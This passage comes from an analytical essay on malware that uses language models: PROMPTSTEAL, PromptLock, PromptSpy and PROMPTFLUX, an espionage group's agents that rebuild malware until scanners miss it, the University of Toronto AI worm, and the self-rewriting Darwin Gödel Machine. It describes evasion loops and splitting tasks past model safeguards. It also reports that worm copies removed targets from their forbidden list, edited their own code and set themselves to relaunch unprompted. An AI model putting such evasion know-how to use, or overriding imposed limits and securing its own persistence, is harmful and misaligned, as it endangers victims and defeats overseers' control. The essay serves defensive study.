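PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of real use. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used hijacked accounts and posed as ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The team called the attached program LAMEHUG and attributed it with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists PROMPTSTEAL as another name for the malware.

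One version posed as an image generator. While the user made pictures, it queried a model for Windows commands to gather system details and documents, ran the commands unchecked and sent the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in a live operation. The wording of the commands could vary, but the requests stored in the malware specified the same kinds of files and the same destination folder. A behavioural detector could look for a program that fills that folder with documents and then sends them out.

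PromptLock caused alarm a month later, when ESET (2025), an antivirus company, found it on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that it was actually a research prototype from New York University. The program contained written requests for a model and an interpreter for Lua, which Hortea and colleagues also used. On each run, the model wrote new Lua scripts, and the program sent it further requests to check whether the scripts had worked and to correct them.

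*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind PromptLock, states that the malware's "binary footprint and execution behavior are different every time", which is true of the scripts but not of the program that requests them. ESET published file hashes for seven samples, and each hash would match every unaltered copy of its sample. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues had also chosen the cipher in advance, so every encryption script had to implement it.

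PromptSpy, Android malware that ESET discovered in February 2026, is designed mainly to give an attacker remote control of the phone. It uses Gemini to lock itself in the list of recent apps, to keep the user from closing it there. The steps for locking an app differ between phones, so PromptSpy sends Gemini a description of the screen, carries out the taps that Gemini suggests and repeats this until the app is locked. The program and the main part of its request stay the same from phone to phone. ESET had not seen PromptSpy on any customer's device, but a website that apparently distributed it suggested an operation aimed at people in Argentina.

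### How far self-rewriting has spread

Google's later reports describe more malware that uses language models, but little of it rewrites itself. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that experiments with AI in malware had not fundamentally changed the threat. The malware in that report most similar to PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE, used Gemini to write a separate program instead of updating itself.

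The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists four malware families that use models to disguise code. Only PROMPTFLUX appears under "dynamic modification", while HONESTCUE appears under payload generation. One passage says that HONESTCUE modifies itself using VBScript, but this is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the February analysis and closely repeats Google's earlier wording about PROMPTFLUX.

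Attackers used the other two families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless-looking filler written by a model. As with older viruses, the filler can reveal the malware. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, and CANFAIL contains comments identifying which blocks of code are never used.

A larger survey also found little use of AI-enabled malware in attacks. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on its customers' computers. Unit 42 says existing methods detected all 12. However, the sample included malware whose only connection to AI was having "ChatGPT" in its file name, and the report does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. The data from customers' computers also end in June 2025, the month Google found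 PROMPTFLUX.

The survey could also have missed self-rewriting malware, because Unit 42 searched for the 405 samples by file hash. A script that rewrote itself every hour would have a new hash each time, so the search would no longer match it. The results are good evidence that the collected files were rare, but they can't show how common rewritten versions of them were.

Google found PROMPTFLUX by looking for calls to Gemini, so it would have missed a similar script that called a model on its author's own server. Still, nearly a year after discovering PROMPTFLUX, Google listed no other example of this kind and had reported no successful attack using PROMPTFLUX. By November 2026, Google was warning mainly about AI systems that attackers run themselves. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes one that analyzed software updates to work out how to attack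 machines that had not installed them.

### Cutting off the model

Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. When malware depends on an outside model, the company that runs the model can contain it in a way that was never possible with Zmist or Simile. Disabling one API key affects every copy that uses it, however different the copies look, and the provider doesn't need access to the infected machines.

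The provider can also see the requests. If 1,000 copies of the hourly version shared a key, they would send 24,000 similar requests a day from one account. Google used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to train Gemini and its filters to refuse such requests, which could also stop copies that used a different key.

The effect of cutting malware off from its language model depends on what the malware needs the model for. PROMPTSTEAL would have no commands to run, and PromptLock would have no scripts. PromptSpy would lose the model's help with staying open, but its remote control would still work. A finished version of PROMPTFLUX would stop changing, but it would remain on the machine and could keep copying itself to other drives. If it had already rewritten itself separately on 1,000 machines, defenders might face 1,000 different scripts, but they would have time to find what the scripts had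 in common, starting with the disabled key.

Attackers know about this weakness. Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because commercial providers might revoke their keys or suspend their accounts. The model received each task separately, without the whole plan. It refused only a few times, although the researchers used no special technique to get around its safeguards.

A cut-off is least effective when the attacker can replace the key. PromptSpy's operators can send it a new Gemini key from their own server. Suppose a provider takes *d* hours to find and disable each key, and the attackers take *r* hours to replace it. The malware is then without a model for a fraction of the time equal to

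r / (d + r)

If the provider takes a day to cut off each key and the attackers take an hour to replace it, the malware is without a working key 4 per cent of the time. PROMPTFLUX's key can't be replaced, so cutting it off once permanently ends access to the language model for the copies already released. Replacing keys requires a working connection to the attackers' server, so defenders can try to block or seize that server instead, but PromptSpy's operators can also change the servers it uses.

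New keys are easy to get. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen ones, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in them. Disabling a stolen key also interrupts service for the customer who owns it. Some attackers register accounts automatically, and Google reports that one group used software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. QUIETVAULT, a password stealer that Google has seen in real attacks, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so its requests presumably come from the victim's own account.

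If malware can use models from several providers, no single company can cut it off. Xanthorox, a criminal service, advertised itself as a privately hosted AI but ran on several companies' products, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts it identified but had no control over the other companies' products. Providers would have to share what they know quickly enough for each to act before the malware switched to another.

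Open-weight models weaken this form of containment further, though the effect depends on where the model runs. PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but reached it through Hugging Face, which hosts models for other people and could still disable the malware's access. PromptLock could use a model on a server the attacker controlled, which left no AI company to refuse the request or close the account. Defenders could still block the connection or ask the server's hosting company to shut it down, as they would with other malware that depends on its author's server. Malware that carries its own model, or installs one on the machines it infects, would avoid both of these measures.

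## GTG-20006: attackers whose agents rebuilt malware after each detection

PROMPTFLUX's author designed it to request rewrites from the victim's machine, so every copy had to contain an access key. An espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 rewrote its malware at its own end, so the malware didn't need a key. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group's agents checked whether security products were detecting its tools. When a product did, the agents changed the malware and retested it until nothing flagged it.

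Anthropic says only that its findings are "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One of the operators was a Russian speaker who went by JackPoterz. Microsoft, which investigated the campaign with help from Anthropic and OpenAI, goes further in *CaptiveCrunch*, identifying the attackers as a branch of Midnight Blizzard with similar techniques and victims.

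The main targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, followed by companies that make military drones and their parts. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the group "hit" that many, but Anthropic's count includes planning and reconnaissance as well as break-ins. In the confirmed thefts, the group copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages offering malware.

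Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations from February 2026 and the hotel campaign from early May. Neither company says how long the rebuilding loop ran or how many versions it produced.

### The agents and the people

Virus writers have always been able to revise a program until a scanner misses it, and Unit 42 had automated the process for scripts in a laboratory. GTG-20006 used an automated version in live espionage. Its agents monitored the malware already in use, identified what a security product had detected, changed that part and rebuilt the program. The group then put the new version on disposable servers, from which victims' machines downloaded it. As with Storm's server-side polymorphism, the engine that altered the malware never reached those machines.

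People chose the targets. Anthropic says they otherwise stepped in mainly to edit the written instructions for its coding agent, Claude Code. Some scheduled jobs, such as renewing stolen logins and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran with nobody involved.

Anthropic's report is less clear about how closely anyone supervised the rebuilding. In one passage Anthropic writes that the agents modified the malware autonomously, and in another that the group "used Claude" to modify it. Anthropic also writes that the agents were designed to keep going until the malware was undetected, but does not say how often they succeeded.

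### Racing the signature

Spies have traditionally built their own tools and used them until defenders wrote signatures to detect them. Replacing each detected tool then took skilled work. Anthropic argues that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders" because agents can now do that work.

An invented example shows how much depends on speed. Suppose a signature reaches users *S* hours after a new version of the malware goes into use, and the attackers then need *R* hours to build a version that the signature misses. If they start work only when the signature appears, they have an undetected version for a fraction of the time equal to

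S / (S + R)

With a signature that takes 24 hours, this gives:

| Time to rebuild | Share of the time undetected | Signatures needed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9% | 3 |
| 5 days | 17% | 5 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 15 |
| 1 hour | 96% | 29 |

A signature that takes the defender a day to produce blocks new infections for five days if the attackers need five days to rebuild their malware, but for only an hour if they need an hour. At the faster rate, the defender has to produce a new signature almost every day. Halving the production time to 12 hours barely helps, because the attackers still go undetected 92 per cent of the time and the defender has to issue 55 signatures a month.

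Once *R* is smaller than *S*, the attackers can also work ahead, finishing the next version while the current one is still undetected and switching as soon as a signature appears, so there is no gap. With a five-day rebuild, working ahead would still leave them blocked for four days in every five. Working ahead also requires some guesswork, because nobody outside the antivirus company knows which part of the program the next signature will match. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the agents instead waited for a detection and then changed whatever had caused it.

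A defender does better by writing signatures for features that take longer to replace. Storm's attackers, for instance, changed their decryption method far less often than their encryption key. In the example, a signature for a feature that takes even an agent five days to redesign would put the attackers back in the second row of the table. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it warns about defenders who rely on "static detections alone".

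The cost argument is also not entirely new, because Storm's packer had already left defenders unable to keep up by using file hashes. An agent can go further and rewrite the program under the packing. A full remote-control tool would cost more to rewrite than the small programs in Hortea and colleagues' experiment, but a spy agency could easily afford it.

Anthropic writes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them.

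### Why the group also froze security updates

Some of GTG-20006's Windows malware stopped the victim's machine from receiving security updates, so new signatures never arrived. The group would have had little reason to do this if rebuilding the malware had been enough to evade signatures.

Rebuilding the malware helps the attackers with the next victim, but a copy already on someone's computer stays the same, and tomorrow's signature may catch it. If the attackers have tested that copy against today's signatures, they can protect it by stopping the machine from getting newer ones. They could also replace the copy, since Microsoft found that the group's control panel could send a new version to an infected machine, but they would have to do this on every machine before the new signature arrived.

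Freezing the updates has drawbacks for the attackers. Microsoft explains that the group's password stealer needed administrator rights to do it. The stealer first tried to get them without the user noticing, and if that failed, it showed the ordinary Windows permission prompt, which the user could refuse. The freeze also stays the same when the malware changes, so an organisation that checks the age of the signatures on each computer can find a frozen machine without recognising any version of the malware.

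### What the rebuilding left alone

An agent that changes only what a security product has flagged leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so successive versions may have a lot in common. The little outside evidence available fits this. Within 25 days, the security company ReversingLabs received five builds of a small program that the group used to load its other malware. Each build had a different file hash, but fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar values, put the five into only two groups. Two well-chosen signatures might therefore have covered them all.

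Five builds in 25 days is also slow for an automated loop, and a person could probably match that pace by hand. The group may have made many more builds that never reached ReversingLabs. ReversingLabs says that its data can't show whether AI produced the builds, and that it had classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. The company sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to stress that it was early, but its claim does suggest that the rebuilding didn't hide the malware from everyone.

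Some of the variety may have come from older methods. Microsoft describes a step-by-step builder in the group's control panel, with options to randomise the names inside a program and encode its text. An operator could use these options to produce a file with a new hash without using a language model.

Microsoft thought that a model might have helped write the password stealer, because its code had a consistent style and full comments explaining each decision. Some comments named the Microsoft signatures that a particular choice was meant to avoid. From comments like these, an analyst can learn which of a product's detections the attackers know about, and therefore which they may not.

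The agents could respond only to detections they could see. If a security company records a match and alerts its own staff without blocking the program, the agents have nothing to react to. Leaving the malware running is risky, but it gives the defender time to study it before the next rebuild.

Much of the campaign did not depend on malware. The group mainly got in through device code phishing, which abuses a sign-in method meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The attacker starts a sign-in and persuades the victim to type the code into a real Microsoft page, which logs the attacker in. This involves no malicious file to scan or rebuild. But the login is logged, and so is the registration of the group's own device with the victim's organisation, which often followed. The hotel attacks required changes to the records that direct Internet traffic, and the phishing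 required lookalike domains. Another security company, ReliaQuest, had described part of this activity by 23 July, seven weeks before Anthropic published its report.

A testing operation can also leave traces. Rapid7 investigated an alert about a user who had run a file from a remote server, and found an exposed directory where an attacker was using generative AI to help test and deliver malware. The behavior of the user's computer triggered the alert, so it would have occurred whatever the file looked like.

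### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see the attackers' activity unusually well because they were working on its platform, but it saw much less of what happened to the victims. Its account leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge how well the rebuilding worked. It doesn't name the security products the agents tested against, or give the detection rates before and after a rebuild, the average time a rebuild took, or the number of failed attempts. Microsoft fills in a little of this, since comments in the password stealer refer to its signatures and the malware froze updates to Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows.

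The report is also Anthropic's own account of misuse it detected and stopped, and outsiders can't check the conversations it is based on. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic gives no overall figures on the scale of misuse, and quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, as saying that the public knows about the case only because Anthropic investigated it. A group that ran the same loop on an open-weight model and its own computers would not appear in any such report.

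Anthropic says it disrupted the operation. As with PROMPTFLUX, cutting off the model would not remove the malware from victims' machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a similar limit in another case from the report. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system that ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect the finished system.

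### How common this is

Anthropic says that the cases in its report are not typical. An earlier study by its staff gives a broader picture. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted what each account had done with AI into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack methods:

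| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or data | 64.7% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

The parts of GTG-20006's method are therefore common among these accounts. Most used AI to write malware and to disguise it, and more than half used it to interfere with security tools, as GTG-20006 did when it froze updates. The study can't show how many accounts combined these parts into an automatic loop. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no category for an agent that carries out a series of steps by itself, so an account that rebuilt malware after every detection would look the same in the table as one that asked for help disguising a single file.

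Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to classify it. The 67.3 per cent is therefore a share of the people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and does not measure how many malware authors use AI. Use of AI to develop malware and other attack tools fell by 12 per cent in the second half of the year, while uses that imply the attacker is already inside a network, such as searching it for accounts, became more common.

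Reports from outside Anthropic suggest that AI has so far changed attackers' speed more than their methods. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) concludes that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of the year added to existing techniques rather than replacing them. In November, BushidoToken observed in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026) that smaller criminal groups were trying out agents that automate break-ins, while affiliates of leading ransomware operations such as Akira and Qilin were conspicuously absent. This is only indirect evidence about loops like GTG-20006's, because it concerns break-ins rather than rebuilding malware. But these gangs make their money without such agents, and attackers whose current tools still get past defenses have little reason to build a system that replaces them every hour.

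## The Toronto worm: an agent that works out a new attack for each machine

GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware with little human help, but people chose the targets. In June 2026, a team under Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto reported a worm that chose its own targets and spread through a test network for a week with nobody directing it. In the paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the team withheld the name of the language model and some design details to avoid helping anyone build a similar worm. An agent worked out a new attack for each machine, but the worm did not try to disguise its code.

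### Encoded and generated attacks

Code Red could break into only web servers with one particular flaw, because its author had written the attack in advance. Guan and colleagues call this encoded logic. Some worms carry several attacks, but the set is fixed at release, so defenders can stop such a worm by fixing every flaw it exploits.

The worm uses what the paper calls generated logic, so it has no preset list of attacks. An agent examines a machine, guesses at a weakness, tries an attack and uses the result to choose the next step. It may get into one machine with a reused password and into the next through an outdated program.

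The Toronto worm exploited published flaws and common mistakes, such as weak passwords and careless settings, and did not look for unknown flaws. Its model was fairly small and lacked much of the necessary technical knowledge. The researchers made up for this with a harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, argues in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that the advance lies in how quickly an attacker can choose attacks on known weaknesses and put them in sequence.

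Three of the test machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 per cent. The test network had no direct Internet access, and the researchers supplied the information about the flaws, although Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, writes that the worm read new security advisories online. The result shows that the worm could apply new instructions, but not that it could find them by itself.

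### A model on captured machines

Google could cut PROMPTFLUX off from its language model by disabling an account. The Toronto worm runs an open-weight model on machines it has captured, so it doesn't depend on an account or author-run server that someone could shut down.

The model needs 80 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor, a chip suited to the parallel calculations that language models perform. Most office computers lack such a processor, as do printers and cameras, so the worm installs a copy of the model only where it finds one. Elsewhere it installs only the agent, which sends its questions to a captured machine that has the model. If that machine goes offline, the agent can switch to another. The victims pay for the computing, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

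The main experiment did not test this arrangement. Each simulated network had five machines that counted as having graphics processors, so 15 simultaneous runs would have needed 75 processors, and the researchers had 30. They put all 30 in a shared pool outside the networks. Agents sent their requests back through the chain of earlier copies to the first infected machine, which passed them to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have stopped every agent, so the runs provide no evidence that the worm can survive losing it.

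The researchers tested separately whether the agent could install the model. They gave it administrator passwords for machines with real graphics processors, and it set up both the worm and a working model in 22 of 32 attempts. Both halves of the design therefore work, but in no run did the worm operate entirely on processors it had captured.

### Fifteen runs

The test network had 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) set up to resemble a company's servers, workstations and small devices. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one agent and left it alone for seven days. They read the worm's logs and also inspected the machines directly, because the worm could alter its own logging code.

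| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 31.3 | 95% |
| Machines taken over | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines running a new copy | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, and several news reports repeat the figure. It is actually the number of machines taken over divided by the number of vulnerabilities found (23.1 / 31.3).

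The paper also reports that 44 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, but its list of attempts on each machine adds up to 337 successes in 996 tries, or 34 per cent. The higher figure may leave out attempts in which the agent never identified the flaw.

The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again, often from a different copy. If every attempt had a 44 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time. The actual chances varied widely between machines. One machine was compromised at the first attempt in all 15 runs, while two others were each compromised only once in about 50 attempts.

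Faulty code caused two thirds of the cases where an agent found the right weakness but failed to exploit it. This is a limit of the model more than of the design, and a better model would probably fail less often.

### A network without defences

All 33 machines were vulnerable and could reach one another, and none had antivirus software, endpoint detection or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues state these limits. They wanted to measure whether the agent could work out attacks, not whether it could find rare targets or stay hidden.

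Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". The objection is serious. The worm needed about three attempts for each machine it captured. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 30 if only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the agent could not tell which.

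Each extra attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the worm. If monitoring software catches one attempt in five, the worm has a 51 per cent chance of making three attempts unnoticed, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of making 30.

Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, says in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and may set off defences by doing strange things. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Goldman that monitoring and login barriers could dramatically change the outcome, but he also called the research an important warning.

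Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, argues in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that real company networks are "messy", which makes it harder for the worm to spread than in a laboratory. But messiness can also help the worm. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, points out in the same article that large companies accumulate old systems and forgotten devices, which are the kind of target the worm looks for.

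Estimates of the possible damage are little more than informed guesses. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of experts on the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available.

### Why one patch no longer stops it

Code Red's victims all needed the same patch, but the Toronto test network would have needed dozens of different repairs, including patches, new passwords and changed settings. In the New York Times report that The Star reprinted, Papernot says "there is no longer a single software fix" that protects machines from the worm.

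The vulnerability signatures that Brumley and colleagues proposed have the same problem, because a filter would need a separate signature for each flaw the worm might use. Attacks that use reused passwords need a different defence, because the worm logs in much as the password's owner would.

Papernot also said that defending against the worm requires "a perfectly secure system", which is not feasible. Keeping the worm off every machine may require that, but stopping an outbreak does not. If each copy infects fewer than one other machine on average before someone removes it, the worm dies out. Each repair leaves it fewer targets, and this version would have had nothing to exploit on a machine without known flaws or careless settings.

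Patching quickly matters more than before, though. Attackers exploited one of the three new flaws in the wild within ten hours of its publication. Ari Herbert-Voss, head of the security company RunSybil, told Goldman that organisations that patch "on human timelines" will fall behind. He advised working out which flaws would give an attacker control, since most organisations already have more flaws than they can fix.

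Defenders can also run similar agents on their own networks, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses. David Lie, a Toronto professor who commented on a draft, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the attacking and repairing uses of AI are "mirrors of each other". Defenders may have an advantage, because they can give their agents the passwords and network plans that a worm has to discover.

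### Dividing the network

Guan and colleagues expect two established practices to slow such a worm, but they did not test either. The first is to divide the network into parts and restrict traffic between them. If the 33 machines had formed three separate groups of 11, a worm starting in one group could have reached only ten other machines. Guan and colleagues say on their web page that even basic division would substantially limit the worm's reach.

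Real companies can't separate their groups completely, because people in different departments have to share files and services. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, shows how much the remaining links matter. His example concerns AI agents that infect one another through messages and shared files, and its numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any two groups of machines. Each entry gives the average number of new infections that one infected member causes before its removal:

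| Route | Before isolation | After isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Within group 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| From group 1 to group 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| From group 2 to group 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Within group 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Overall growth per round | 1.092 | 0.381 |

Before isolation, the infection would die out in either group alone, since both figures are below one. It grows because the groups keep reinfecting each other. If *a* and *d* are the figures within the groups, both below one, and *b* and *c* are the figures between them, the infection grows when

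bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here *bc* is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14. After isolation, *bc* falls to 0.008 and the right-hand side rises to 0.57, so the infection dies out even though no route has closed completely.

The second practice is zero-trust access, which means checking identity and permission at every request instead of trusting any machine inside the network. This would make a captured machine less useful for attacking others. It would not stop a worm from attacking a flaw in a service that the machine has permission to use, and stolen passwords may pass the check. In the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Papernot recommends multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, in addition to a password.

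In one run, which was left out of the results, the researchers accidentally included a file of administrator passwords for the test network in the worm's package. The worm's copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the agents but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network a second time. A company that cleaned its machines without changing its passwords could be reinfected in the same way.

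Restrictions also need to be somewhere the worm can't reach. The researchers gave the worm a list of addresses it must not attack, but several times a copy removed its next target from the list. The barriers that held were on the host computers, outside the virtual machines. In a company, this favours a separate firewall over one on each computer, which a worm with administrator rights could switch off.

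### Traces the worm left

The worm did not vary its code on purpose, so a signature from one captured copy would probably have matched most of the others. A few copies did edit their own code to get past an obstacle, and in two runs a copy set the machine to relaunch it if someone shut it down, though nobody had instructed the worm to do either.

The worm also behaved consistently. Guan and colleagues list connections on unusual ports, new login keys on captured machines and the same stolen passwords used on one machine after another. They warn that the worm left these traces because they chose not to hide it, and that an attacker could have the model work on evasion too. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test how well that would work. The experiment shows that an agent can adapt its attacks. The evidence about attempts to avoid detection comes from PROMPTFLUX and GTG-20006.

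An attacker could easily change the ports. Other traces would be harder to remove, because the worm has to look for machines and try attacks that often fail. Agee said that "even a basic monitoring setup" could flag some of this activity. Limiting the rate of new connections, which worked well against Slammer, would barely slow this worm, because it spends hours on a few targets instead of contacting thousands.

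### Processors, model files and time

The worm also has to reach a language model, so defenders can start by protecting the few machines able to run one. Only five of the 33 test machines counted as having a suitable graphics processor. A company can put such machines in a separate part of the network, restrict who may log in and investigate unexplained heavy use. If it has none, agents on its network must send their queries to a captured machine elsewhere. Blocking that connection would leave the agents in place but unable to plan new attacks.

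Suitable processors are not rare worldwide. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices that 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory.

Copying the model to a new machine is also conspicuous. A model that filled a quarter of an 80-gigabyte processor's memory would be a 20-gigabyte file, about 600,000 times the size of Simile. O'Reilly told Goldman that moving such files creates unusual traffic that security teams could detect, but that this advantage will shrink as models get smaller. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts made the same point about another experiment, but they had models of hundreds of gigabytes in mind. The Toronto worm's model was much smaller, and machines with graphics processors often download models for legitimate reasons.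 The worm also copies the file only to those machines, since the others just send questions.

The worm's slowness helps defenders most. It needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half of the network. In Moore and colleagues' simulation of Code Red, defenders had only two hours to distribute a signature. If somebody sees an alert, five days is enough time to investigate it, isolate machines and change passwords.

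The number of infected machines at first grew at a roughly constant rate, whereas a worm like Code Red spreads faster as it gains copies. The difference is possibly because the Toronto worm's copies shared a limited supply of processors. A worm that captured more processors as it spread might therefore accelerate. Faster hardware or more efficient models would also shorten the five days.

The need for large processors may not last either. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) report on experiments at Anthropic with cheap devices such as Android TV boxes, and estimate that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves between such devices. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

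Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, summarises some of the limits. Anthropic's researchers had not built a complete self-copying system. Their test of spreading between emulated devices left a connection open without a password, so they treat its success rate as an upper bound. A 26-billion-parameter model that they ran across 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second.

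At that speed, an attack that needed 300 answers of 500 tokens each would take about four and a half days per target. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such a worm to take days to double in number. But it could use devices that few people monitor, and defenders would no longer have a small group of powerful machines to protect first.

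## The Darwin Gödel Machine: what could identify an agent that rewrites itself

The Toronto worm adapted its attacks but mostly didn't change its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a harmless research system in which an agent rewrites its own code to become a better programmer. The name comes from a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

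The agent changes its harness, which at first gives the language model only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its earlier test runs and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
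4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so part of that gain came from choosing an agent that happened to suit those tasks. The SWE-bench result may be too high for the same reason.

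The new harness could edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These improvements still worked when Zhang and colleagues replaced the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the new one solved 59.5 per cent. A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent.

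Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that made the changes, stayed the same, and so did the code that managed the archive. Later systems can change more. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools during a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each improved their own harness on three benchmarks, though only through limited edits to chosen parts.

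In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) changed the model as well as the harness. Their task agent sorted Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges. Changes to the harness raised its accuracy from 13.5 to 50 per cent, and training the model raised it to 70.1 per cent. But a separate agent, running on an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose all the changes. In November, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) still covered only systems with a fixed model and described changing the harness and model together as a growing research interest.

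### Preserving an aim instead of a function

A mutation engine like Simile's had to preserve what the virus did. If P is the old program and P′ the new one, then ideally

P′(x) = P(x) for every input x

The tests in LLMalMorph, which compared each variant's requests to Windows with the original's, came close to this standard.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a much looser test. A new agent had to be able to edit code, and its score on the programming tasks affected how often the system built on it. It could solve the tasks in any way. An agent that wants to preserve only its aim needs

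score(P′) ≥ some minimum

where the score measures how well the program achieves the aim. Many more programs meet this condition, and they can behave very differently. Suppose an agent's aim is to keep a family's photographs available to all its members. One version might email the pictures, the next might put them on a website, and another might copy them to a relative's computer. A detector that looked for the emails would miss the other two versions.

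The aim still limits what the agent can do, since every version has to get the pictures to the family. A defender who knew the aim could watch the family's devices. But the defender may not know the aim, and it is hard to infer from the code. Cohen showed that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, and two programs with the same aim need not be equivalent.

The agent also has difficulty preserving an aim. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agent worse in those respects. Similarly, a loose agent could check that a new version still wrote good code, but its tests might not detect a change in what that version was trying to achieve.

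### An argument that containment must fail

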